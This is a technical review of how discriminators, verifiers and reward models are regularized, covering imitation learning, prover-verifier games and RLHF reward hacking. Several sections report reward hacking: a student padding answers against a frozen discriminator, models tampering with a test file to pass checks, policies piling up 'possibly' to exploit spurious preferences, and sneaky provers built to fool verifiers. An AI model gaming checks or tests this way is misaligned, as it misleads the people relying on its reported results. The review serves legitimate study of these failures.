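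The limit on the reward's slope also depends on how the reward is computed from the discriminator's output $D$. If the discriminator's slope is at most $k$, the slope of $-\log(1-D)$ is at most $k/(1-D)$. That is about $k$ early in training, when the agent is easy to recognize and $D$ is near 0, and $2k$ once the discriminator can no longer tell agent from expert and $D=0.5$. The slope of the reward $\log D$ is at most $k/D$, which is $100k$ at $D=0.01$, so this reward can be steepest when the agent is least competent. Blondé and colleagues suggest that this is why $\log D$ did so badly in their tests.

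The standard runs, including the failed ones without a reward penalty, added small random noise to the next action in the value network's target. Blondé and colleagues show that this roughly amounts to penalizing the value network's slope with respect to the action. Since smoothing the value network directly in this way didn't prevent the failures, the reward penalty must contribute something else, perhaps smoothness with respect to the state, or simply a discriminator that overfits less.

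### Where to penalize, and how strongly

Blondé and colleagues compared three places to apply the gradient penalty: on lines between expert and agent data, around expert data (as in DRAGAN), and around agent data. All three closed much of the gap to the expert on nearly every task. Applying the penalty on the lines gave the highest returns and the steadiest training on all but the easiest task. They suggest that smoothing along these lines creates a path of gradually rising rewards from the agent's behaviour to the expert's, and that this path shortens as the agent improves.

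However, the comparison poorly isolates the effect of location. The noise in the two local versions had a variance of 10 in each dimension. For a robot whose states and actions total 23 numbers, a noisy copy is typically about 15 units from the original, although the program clips each observation to between −5 and 5. Many of the penalized points were therefore far from both the agent and the expert, and the two local versions covered much the same region. Smaller noise might have changed the ranking.

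A one-sided penalty worked about as well as a two-sided one, as it had for image GANs. A target gradient norm of 0 worked poorly unless the penalty was very weak. R1 and R2 also use this target, but their convergence proof covers only training near the equilibrium. While the agent is still far from the expert, it needs a discriminator with enough slope to rank its actions.

To check whether the penalty really limited the slope where the agent acted, Blondé and colleagues tracked the quantity

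$$\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\;\|\nabla D(s,a)\|-1)^2\big)$$

on the agent's own actions. It equals 1 if the slope is at most 1, and falls to 0.37 at a slope of 2 and 0.02 at a slope of 3. It stayed close to 1 with the penalty on lines, between 0.1 and 0.7 with the local penalties, and near 0 without a penalty. Raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 10 raised it steadily. Settings with higher values also earned higher returns. This is good evidence that the penalty does what it is supposed to do, but weaker evidence that the lower slope causes the higher return, since a stronger penalty also makes it harder for the discriminator to memorize the expert.

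### Half a million agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the claim on a far larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, using four reinforcement-learning algorithms and seven ways of regularizing the discriminator. Five tasks involved moving a simulated body, and five used a simulated hand to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Two of the hand tasks used demonstrations by people instead of trained agents. The first round of experiments varied 57 settings at random, and the main round varied 43. For each regularizer, they reported the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what a user could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings.

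Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay (which shrinks the weights at every update) tied just behind it. Dropout and weight decay are ordinary regularizers with no connection to GAN theory, and both had to be strong. The best dropout rates were 50% for the inputs and 75% for the hidden neurons, and the best weight decay was much larger than is usual in supervised learning.

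The table compares these results with those of Blondé and colleagues for off-policy training.

| Discriminator | Blondé's base settings | Orsini's broad search |
|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | almost no reward on all but the easiest task | excellent on the four easiest tasks, worse on harder ones |
| Spectral normalization only | far below the expert | best overall |
| Gradient penalty only | close to the expert | slightly behind spectral normalization |
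| Penalty with target norm 0 | poor unless very weak | slightly worse than 1 on most tasks, clearly better on one with human data |

Those four easiest tasks include robots for which Blondé and colleagues had found the penalty essential. The discriminator's learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Without a regularizer, Orsini and colleagues got the best results with a rate of 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. With spectral normalization, a gradient penalty, dropout or weight decay, the rate mattered much less. Orsini and colleagues suspect that slowing the discriminator's learning this much is itself a form of regularization. Blondé and colleagues had changed only one or a few techniques at a time from a single base configuration. They could therefore show that the penalty made that configuration work, but not that every configuration needs it.

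In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also encourage a small Lipschitz constant, so the results don't contradict their claim. Weight decay does this by keeping the weight matrices small, and dropout by making the output depend less on any one neuron. They may be right, but Orsini and colleagues compared the regularizers by the agents' returns, not the discriminators' slopes. It is equally plausible that all these methods help by reducing overfitting, with a smaller slope as a side effect. The reply also doesn't explain why spectral normalization, which limits the slope explicitly, did badly in one study and well in the other.

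Results with human demonstrations fit the overfitting explanation well. Orsini and colleagues found that with human data, regularization helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better. They suggest that a discriminator can fit a person's quirks more easily than a trained agent's. On the two tasks with human data, the best regularizer was a loss that treats the agent's behaviour as unlabelled instead of as wrong, which imposes no Lipschitz limit. Two tasks are too few to generalize from, but a verifier trained on human judgements may face a similar problem.

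Orsini and colleagues also cast doubt on the slope-based explanation for the failure of $\log D$. This reward is always negative, so in tasks where a fall ends the episode, an agent can raise its total reward by falling early. After they corrected for this bias, $\log D$ performed only marginally worse than the best reward function on tasks with demonstrations from trained agents. Blondé and colleagues had used the same correction and still got poor results, so something else in their setup must have contributed.

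### When only the scores reach the learner

In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced the policy with a planner. At each step, the planner samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores each one with the discriminator and a value network. It then averages the sequences, giving exponentially more weight to those with better scores. It never uses the gradient of either network. Han and colleagues report that spectral normalization "appeared to have improved" training when applied to the discriminator, but made no noticeable difference when applied to the value network. They give no figures and say they did not rigorously test some of their implementation choices for statistical significance. Their observation agrees with the larger study but is only weak additional evidence.

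A Lipschitz constraint can help even when no gradient passes through the discriminator, as the example of two normal distributions shows. If the expert's numbers have mean 1 and the agent's have mean −1, both with standard deviation 0.1, the optimal discriminator is $\sigma(200x)$. The agent's outputs −1.1 and −0.9 then both receive a reward $-\log(1-D)$ below $10^{-78}$, so the agent has practically no way to learn that −0.9 is closer to the expert's numbers. With the 1-Lipschitz score $f(x)=x$ as the reward, the two outputs differ by 0.2, which is enough for a policy gradient to use.

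Changing the reward formula achieves the same thing here. If the reward is the discriminator's score before the sigmoid, $200x$, the two rewards differ by 40. An algorithm that divides advantages by their spread would make the same update with $200x$ as with $x$. Scaling all the scores down therefore has no effect on such a learner, and a limit on the discriminator matters only if it changes the scores relative to one another, for example by removing a peak around memorized data. Orsini and colleagues found that the score before the sigmoid was the best reward for demonstrations from trained agents.

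The case for a Lipschitz limit is therefore narrower in imitation learning than in image GANs. The argument that the limit is indispensable assumes a bootstrapped value network and a policy trained by following that network's gradient. GRPO has neither, since it only compares several answers to the same prompt. The argument about overfitting doesn't depend on how the policy learns from the reward, so it could also apply to verifiers. But it supports any method that stops the discriminator or verifier from memorizing its training data, and in the largest comparison dropout and weight decay did this about as well as a gradient penalty.

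## 2021 to 2026: how verifiers and discriminators of language models are kept stable

In imitation learning, dropout and weight decay worked about as well as a gradient penalty, so a judge that passes on only its scores may not need a Lipschitz limit. Researchers who train language models against learned verifiers and discriminators have often not used one. The six studies in this section list many stabilizing measures, but no gradient penalty, spectral normalization or other limit on how sharply the scores can change. Their measures limit how large the scores can grow, how quickly the judge learns, how capable it is, or what data it learns from.

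### Who moves first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover–verifier game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier's loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover is always trained to make the verifier answer "yes", so its loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the verifier gives to "yes", even when the correct answer is no. The goal is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

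Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies, which in practice are their weights.

| Order of moves | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before the question is known | yes | nothing |
| Both commit together, before the question is known | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
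| Prover commits first | no | the prover sends nothing informative |
| Verifier commits after the question is known | no | the verifier just fixes the right answer |

If the prover commits first, informative messages increase its loss. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common. If the messages reveal the answer, the verifier will give "yes" a probability of 0 whenever the answer is no, and the prover's loss is infinite. If they carry no information, the verifier can do no better than 1/2, and the prover's loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. If the verifier commits first, it can accept only valid proofs, and the prover's best response is to supply them.

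The guarantee for the verifier-first game is strong because it covers every possible prover. But it holds only at an exact equilibrium and if the verifier's network can represent a complete and sound strategy. It also applies to which messages the verifier accepts, not to how sharply its output changes between similar messages.

### Toy games in which the prover receives a gradient

Anil and colleagues checked whether gradient descent finds a good equilibrium in a very small game. The prover can send a valid proof only if the answer is yes and a "no" signal only if the answer is no, but it can always send an uninformative message. Let $\rho$ be the verifier's probability of "yes" after a valid proof, divided by its probability of "yes" after an uninformative message. The prover's loss changes with the probability of sending a valid proof at the rate

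$$-\log\rho\quad\text{(verifier held fixed)},\qquad -\log\rho+(\rho-1)\quad\text{(verifier expected to adapt)}$$

With $\rho=2$, these rates are −0.69 and 0.31. A prover that treats the verifier as fixed lowers its loss by sending more proofs, and training converges to the good equilibrium. A prover that anticipates the verifier's response learns to send none, because sending more proofs in the "yes" cases makes an uninformative message in the "no" cases stronger evidence for "no". In a Wasserstein GAN, holding the optimal critic fixed gives the same gradient as letting it adapt. The two gradients differ here because the prover's loss is not the negative of the verifier's loss.

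The convergence proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and uses label smoothing, which keeps its probabilities away from 0 and 1. With smoothing strength $\lambda$, these probabilities settle at $(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$, or 0.955 and 0.045 for $\lambda=0.05$.

In a second game, the verifier must determine whether a 10×10-pixel image contains a blue or a red plus sign. It sees only parts of the image, and the prover can direct where it looks by sending a list of 32 numbers. To test the trained verifiers, Anil and colleagues froze them and either kept training the prover or adjusted the message directly to make it more convincing. The verifiers accepted all true cases and rejected at least 99% of false ones. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of the false cases. The tables label these figures precision, while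 the captions also call them specificity. Specificity fits better, because a verifier that accepts everything would have a precision of 0.5 on balanced data, not 0. The results for the plus signs are the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

In both games, the prover learned from the verifier's gradient, as a GAN generator learns from its discriminator's, so a Lipschitz limit on the verifier would have acted directly on the prover's training signal. The researchers didn't use one, although two of them, Anil and Grosse, had developed GroupSort for Lipschitz networks three years earlier. The team suspected that advances in GAN training might help and left the question to future work. They restricted what the verifier could see, updated it five times per prover update in the first game, and used label smoothing in the second. They also gave the prover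 extra updates once the verifier's accuracy stayed high.

### Training language models in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues turned the verifier-first game into a training procedure for language models. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns from solutions by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
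2. The prover also starts from its original weights and trains against this verifier, which stays fixed. Its instructions tell it to be helpful or sneaky.
3. In the main runs, the round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data.

Only the data carry over from one round to the next. Within a round, each network trains against a fixed target, so the weights can't circle the equilibrium as they do in a GAN, where the two networks respond to each other at every update. The sneaky prover will usually find weaknesses in the fixed verifier, and the next verifier learns from them.

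The prover's reward depends on a centred score, which is the verifier's score minus the average score for the same problem and role. If the centred score is positive, it becomes the reward, with its sign reversed if the solution doesn't fit the prover's role. If it is zero or less, the reward is −1. For example, a helpful prover receives 2, −1 and −1 for correct solutions with centred scores of 2, −0.5 and −5. The reward can also fall below −1, since an incorrect solution with a centred score of 3 receives −3.

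This rule discards all differences between below-average scores, but it also makes the reward jump at the average. If a correct solution's centred score falls from 0.01 to −0.01, its reward falls from 0.01 to −1. Even a very smooth verifier would therefore produce a reward with no finite Lipschitz constant.

Yet this reward worked better than a smoother one without the jump, which gave solutions that fit the prover's role their raw score and all others −2. With the smoother reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize style instead of correctness. A very small classifier could easily tell the two provers apart throughout training with the smoother reward. With the jump reward,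 it could tell them apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find convincing errors, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People given 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work. A small KL penalty kept the prover near its original state, but Kirchner and colleagues used a default strength and did not test how much the penalty contributed. Stopping rounds early made no qualitative difference from using fixed-length rounds.

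The helpful prover remained less accurate than one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, reported accuracies of 60% and 80% respectively and tried to remove the gap by splitting the prover's job. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator then rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes convincing solutions that reach a different answer. On 1,024 grade-school math problems, the solver scored 57.0%, the solver with its translator scored 56.9%, and a single prover trained much as in the earlier experiment scored 22.3%.

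These accuracies are weak evidence about the verifier's stability. The translator sees the solver's answer and earns a reward for repeating it, so it can keep the solver's accuracy even if the verifier is poor. The single prover had to write its proof without first working out the answer, which Kim and Lee suggest may be another main cause of its low score. They didn't test whether people could check the translations more easily. One printed translation from the final round computes 42 and 126 but gives the answer 168 without showing the addition.

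### Discriminators that learn from examples

Other researchers have adapted adversarial imitation learning to language models. Their discriminators learn from examples of good text, without a sneaky prover.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only the text of its answers. Their discriminator compares the teacher's and student's answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry loss. This is the relativistic loss from R3GAN, but without the R1 and R2 gradient penalties.

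In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learned a reward from worked solutions written by people or stronger models. Their discriminator can score every token, one token in fifteen, or only the last one.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combined a discriminator with an automatic check. An output that passes the check gets a reward equal to the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it, and any other output gets 0. A bug fix therefore gets a high reward only if it passes its tests and resembles a programmer's fix. On bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed about as small as people's.

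All three groups train the language model with GRPO, so it receives only scores and no gradient from the discriminator.

| Measure | Chi and colleagues | Fanconi and colleagues | Damani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator warm-up | one pass through the data, alongside the student | 250 steps | 20 steps |
| Discriminator updates per model update | 1 | 3 | 1, but only if its accuracy is below 80% |
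| Replay of old outputs | none listed | the 50 latest batches | recent outputs and a sample of all earlier ones |
| Limit on the reward | none before normalization | clipping | always between 0 and 1 |
| Advantages divided by their spread | yes | yes | no |
| Lipschitz limit | none listed | none listed | none listed |

Fanconi and colleagues mention the Wasserstein GAN only as a direction for future work on the instability they saw when the discriminator scored every token. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their measures reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

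### How large the scores can grow

The verifier of Kirchner and colleagues minimizes the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(V_{\text{correct}}-V_{\text{incorrect}}\big)+\lambda V^2$$

where $V$ is the score. The squared term, meant to centre the scores at 0, also stops them from drifting apart. If a correct solution always beats an incorrect one, the best scores are $g/2$ and $-g/2$, where the gap $g$ satisfies $\sigma(-g)=\lambda g/2$. For example, $\lambda=0.01$ gives a gap of 3.9 and $\lambda=0.1$ a gap of 2.1.

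Limiting the size of the scores does not limit how sharply they change between similar solutions. Even with $\lambda=0.01$, the verifier can give nearly 2 to one solution and nearly −2 to another that differs by a single digit.

Kim and Lee use the same kind of penalty with $\lambda=0.005$ and a standard classification loss, but their formula squares the verifier's probability rather than its score before the sigmoid. Since a probability is at most 1, the penalty can't exceed 0.005, and the loss on a correct solution still falls as its score goes to infinity. If their code penalizes the score itself, the loss is lowest at a score of about 3.4 for correct solutions and −3.4 for incorrect ones.

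The difference matters little to the provers, because Kim and Lee centre the scores within each group and divide them by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does. In a group of eight answers, this keeps every advantage below 2.7, however far apart the scores are. This may be one reason the relativistic loss worked for Chi and colleagues without a gradient penalty, while the small image GANs on StackedMNIST diverged even with R1. In those GANs, the generator received a larger gradient when the discriminator steepened. In Chi and colleagues' setup, a steeper discriminator can change which answers score well, but it can't make the advantages any larger. The student also starts as a competent language model, and a weak KL penalty keeps it near its starting point.

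If normalization already limits the advantages, clipping the scores first should add little. Fanconi and colleagues tested this on grade-school math with a small Llama model:

| Range of token rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| unlimited | 58% |

The confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, and there is no trend from tight to loose clipping. All the runs kept the replay buffer, the KL penalty and the three discriminator updates, so clipping might matter more without them.

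Damani and colleagues have a different reason for bounding the reward. If the discriminator is optimal, its score before the sigmoid is $\log r$, where $r$ is how many times likelier the output is to come from a person than from the model. This score is negative for outputs that look like the model's, so a correct answer could earn less than the 0 for an incorrect one. The probability $D=r/(1+r)$ is always positive. They show that the average reward is then

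$$\alpha\Big(\frac12-\frac{\Delta}{4}\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of outputs that pass the check and $\Delta$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that runs from 0 to 2.

But a bounded reward can shrink to almost zero. If the discriminator easily recognizes the model's outputs and gives every one a probability of 0.001, passing the check raises the reward by only 0.001. Damani and colleagues don't divide advantages by their spread, so the training signal shrinks too, although an adaptive optimizer could compensate for some of this.

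### How fast the judge learns

Damani and colleagues limit the discriminator by not updating it whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80%. Fanconi and colleagues instead update the discriminator three times for each update of the language model, because they expect an undertrained discriminator to give noisy rewards that the model can exploit. Users of the original GAN loss faced the same choice between an inaccurate discriminator and an uninformative one. The Wasserstein critic was meant to remove this choice, since a critic with a limited slope remains useful when it is accurate.

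The clearest evidence on timing comes from Chi and colleagues, who removed each part of the warm-up separately. In the full method, the student first learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The table shows GPT-4o's quality ratings for a 7-billion-parameter student.

| Training | Main test set | Average of three other test sets |
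|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Full adversarial method | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Without student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, adversarial training gave no improvement over simple copying. The differences are small and have no error ranges, but the teacher scored only 51.7 on the main test set. The choice of discriminator loss had a smaller effect. With a 3-billion-parameter student, replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classification loss lowered the main score from 48.9 to 47.9.

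When Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator in advance and froze it, the student began reward hacking after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no reward hacking in a run of about 2,400 steps. Even so, the adversarially trained students usually wrote longer answers than the teacher, and they excluded checkpoints with unacceptable answer lengths when choosing which models to evaluate.

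Damani and colleagues observed a similar correction during training. In an arithmetic task where a model can pass by tampering with the test file, cheating rose at around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero. They think the discriminator learned to recognize cheating as typical of the model. The final cheating rate was 1%, compared with more than 96% for models trained only on the automatic check, at all three KL strengths they tried. The result depended on multiplying the two rewards. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, a cheating answer could still earn a reward for passing the check, and the method worked much worse on this task.

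### How capable the judge is

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, measured by the computing power used to pre-train it relative to the prover.

| Verifier's share of the prover's compute | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | unstable training and weak provers with barely readable solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | provers took longer to fool the verifier in later rounds |
| equal | accurate provers, but unreadable solutions and no gain in the verifier's robustness |

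A verifier that is too small may be unable to check the solutions, and one that resembles the prover too closely may make mistakes that the sneaky prover can predict. Kirchner and colleagues offer these explanations cautiously, because they tuned the mixture of training data only for the verifier at 1/1,000, and verifiers at the extremes might have needed other settings.

Within the working range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of the three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute. Two of the three still worked until the fifth round against a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute.

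By contrast, Chi and colleagues got their best results with a discriminator the same size as the student. Enlarging the discriminator from 3 to 7 billion parameters for the smaller student lowered the main score from 48.9 to 47.8, and enlarging it from 7 to 14 billion for the larger student lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5. They did not test smaller discriminators. Recognizing a teacher's answers also differs from verifying solutions, since it requires no judgement about whether a solution is correct.

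Restricting a network's size does not limit its Lipschitz constant. The function $\sigma(wx)$ has only one weight, but its steepest slope is $w/4$, which has no upper bound. A small verifier's score may jump in fewer places, but each jump can still be steep.

### What the judge learns from

A discriminator that sees only the latest outputs can stop recognizing old ones, and the model may then return to producing them. Replaying old outputs is meant to prevent this. Kirchner and colleagues give all earlier rounds equal weight. The mixture of rounds was the main setting they tuned, but they don't report results for the alternatives. Kim and Lee double the weight with each round, so the latest of four rounds supplies 8/15 of the data. Damani and colleagues draw half of each batch from recent outputs and half from a random sample of all outputs so far.

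The choice of labels had a much larger measured effect. If a discriminator treats every expert solution as good and every model solution as bad, it can succeed by recognizing the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore count the model's solution as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's. On grade-school math, this raised the trained model's accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47.

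Damani and colleagues found a similar shortcut in story writing. A discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories then swung widely during training. Training was steadier and the reward from the automatic judge was higher when the discriminator instead read a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. This measure comes closest to limiting how sharply the score can change, because rewording a story can't affect its reward unless the description changes. But another language model writes the descriptions, and a small edit to a story could change them abruptly, so the score has no guaranteed Lipschitz bound.

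Another data measure pushes the discriminator to be sharper. Fanconi and colleagues take correct expert solutions, change a number or flip an arithmetic sign, and label the results as bad. To learn these labels, the discriminator must change its score substantially in response to a very small edit. Adding such examples raised the chance that it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one from 77% to as much as 85%, and raised the gain from choosing the best of 16 solutions from 8 points to as much as 18. The accuracy of the model trained on its rewards barely changed, at 56% to 58%.

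## 2024 to 2026: bounded, coarser and smoother rewards tested against reward hacking

Most of the discriminators in the previous section kept learning, so they could correct errors that the language model had begun to exploit. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed because collecting new comparisons during training is expensive, so the language model can exploit the same error until training ends. A KL penalty is the usual protection, but it also limits how much the language model can learn. Researchers have therefore tried keeping scores small, merging nearly equal scores, steering the language model away from places where its reward changes sharply, and discounting rewards that a small error could reverse. One group trains the reward model itself to resist small changes to its input, which is the closest of these methods to a gradient penalty on a discriminator.

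Many of these experiments measure reward hacking with a "gold" model that stands in for human judgement. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against that reward model. The gold model then evaluates the policy. A better result means that the gold model rates the policy more highly, and people might disagree with that rating.

### Keeping the scores small

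A reward model usually consists of a language model with one linear layer, the head, on top. The language model turns the prompt and response into a vector $h$, the hidden state, and the head multiplies it by a weight vector $w$. The gap between a winning and a losing response is then

$$r_{\text{win}}-r_{\text{lose}}=\|w\|\,\|h_{\text{win}}-h_{\text{lose}}\|\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between $w$ and the difference of the two hidden states. The Bradley–Terry loss always falls as this gap widens. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that $\|w\|$ stays close to its starting value of about 1, so the gap has to widen through the hidden states. During training, the distance between them grew and became more variable. Hong and colleagues blame the growing spread of hidden-state norms for over-optimization, in which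 a reward model keeps improving on familiar data but not on new prompts or new kinds of response.

Their remedy adds a penalty that pushes the scores in each batch to sum to zero. For a batch of $B$ comparisons, it is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_{i,\text{win}}+r_{i,\text{lose}}\big)\right)^{2}$$

This resembles the score penalties in prover–verifier games, but those square each score separately, whereas this formula squares the average, so scores of 100 and −100 cancel out and incur no penalty. Hong and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls each score back in proportion to its size, but the gradient they give is for the average of the squared scores. The formula above has the same gradient for every score in the batch. A reward model could bring the penalty to zero by subtracting one constant from all its scores, which would leave the gaps between scores and the advantages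 unchanged. The hidden-state norms did become less spread out with the penalty, so either Hong and colleagues' code differs from the formula or the penalty works for another reason.

Hong and colleagues trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on responses from 17 language models. They tested the reward models on familiar and new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models or from four others. With the ordinary loss, agreement with the gold model's ranking (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 means identical rankings) was 0.705 on new prompts and fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. The penalty gave the best agreement in all four combinations. A loss that ignores the size of the scores did poorly in all four, while a loss that stops rewarding score gaps beyond a fixed width sometimes beat the ordinary loss. It therefore seems useful to limit the size of the scores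 moderately, but not to remove size from the loss.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model shows a trade-off. The table gives its accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward-model test whose hard pairs differ only subtly.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
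| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty changed which mistakes the reward model made but hardly changed their number. Even so, in reinforcement learning with the 8-billion-parameter reward models, it cut response length by 40% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, and raised the win rate by 7%. Reward models often favour long answers, so the shorter responses suggest less reward hacking. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a different family than the reward model. In a smaller experiment, where both were Qwen models, the gold model's score stopped rising halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one.

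However, the 8-billion-parameter reward model without the penalty was a published one that another team had trained, so other differences in training may account for some of the improvement.

### Treating near-ties as ties

A reward model with small scores can still prefer one of two equally good answers. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity and propose two measures to replace ordinary accuracy. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance below which a difference in score counts as a tie:

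$$\text{discriminative ability}=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\varepsilon\mid u(a)>u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity}=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\varepsilon\mid u(a)=u(b)\big)$$

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has six correct answers across the singles and doubles events. With a tolerance of 3, the reward model Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83% on this prompt but a specificity of only 25%. The table shows its scores for five of the answers and the advantages they would have if a policy sampled exactly these five.

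| Answer | Correct | Score | Advantage | Advantage after merging near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | −6.7 | −0.4 |

With the raw scores, the update would discourage two correct answers, and it would discourage one of them more strongly than the wrong answer. Shrinking the scores wouldn't help under GRPO's usual normalization, which magnifies tiny differences. If four equally good answers score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, their normalized advantages are −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3.

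Viswanathan and colleagues show that even a reward model that always ranks better answers above worse ones can have this fault. Suppose quality has two levels, and the score equals quality plus uniform noise of at most half the gap between the levels. The noise can never put a worse answer above a better one. But with $\varepsilon$ measured as a fraction of the gap, discriminative ability is $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ and specificity is $\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$. The average of the two is at most 5/6, at $\varepsilon=2/3$. A threshold halfway between the levels raises both to 1. This proof assumes that someone knows where to put the threshold, so they estimate the groups instead:

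1. Score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's neurons. The variation between the scores indicates how uncertain the reward model is.
2. For every pair of responses, treat the two scores as normally distributed and compute the probability that they differ by less than a chosen amount.
3. Merge responses into clusters in which this probability exceeds a chosen level for every pair.
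4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the rank as the reward.

For Skywork V1 they chose a difference of 10 and a probability of 0.8. If the variation between repeated scores is small, these settings divide the five Wimbledon answers into two clusters and produce the last column of the table. Merging removes the spurious difference between the two highest-scoring winners, and the wrong answer no longer scores higher than Farah. But merging can't reverse a wrong order. Cabal and Farah share a cluster with the wrong answer, so training would still discourage both.

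The same trade-off appears on the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark where prompts can have several good answers. Each cell shows the value for the raw scores, then for the clusters.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 |
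| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 |

GRM's accuracy fell from 83% to 35% on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every good answer to score higher than every bad one, though Viswanathan and colleagues call the losses in discriminative ability modest.

They then tested whether coarser rewards reduce reward hacking. They trained reward models on a mixture of useful comparisons, in which one response followed the instructions and the other did not, and spurious ones, which favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of the comparisons were spurious, a policy trained on the raw scores first improved at the task, then got worse as it hedged more. In one example, it answered a riddle with ever more repetitions of "possibly". A policy trained on clustered rewards hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions. Clipping extreme scores worked well with 10%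 spurious comparisons but failed badly with 20%. The policies and these reward models all started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The benefit varied greatly among existing reward models. The next table shows the Llama policy's accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, averaged over three runs. The policy scored 47.2% before this training.

| Reward model | Weak KL penalty (0.01), raw | Weak KL penalty, clustered | Strong KL penalty (0.05), raw | Strong KL penalty, clustered |
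|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

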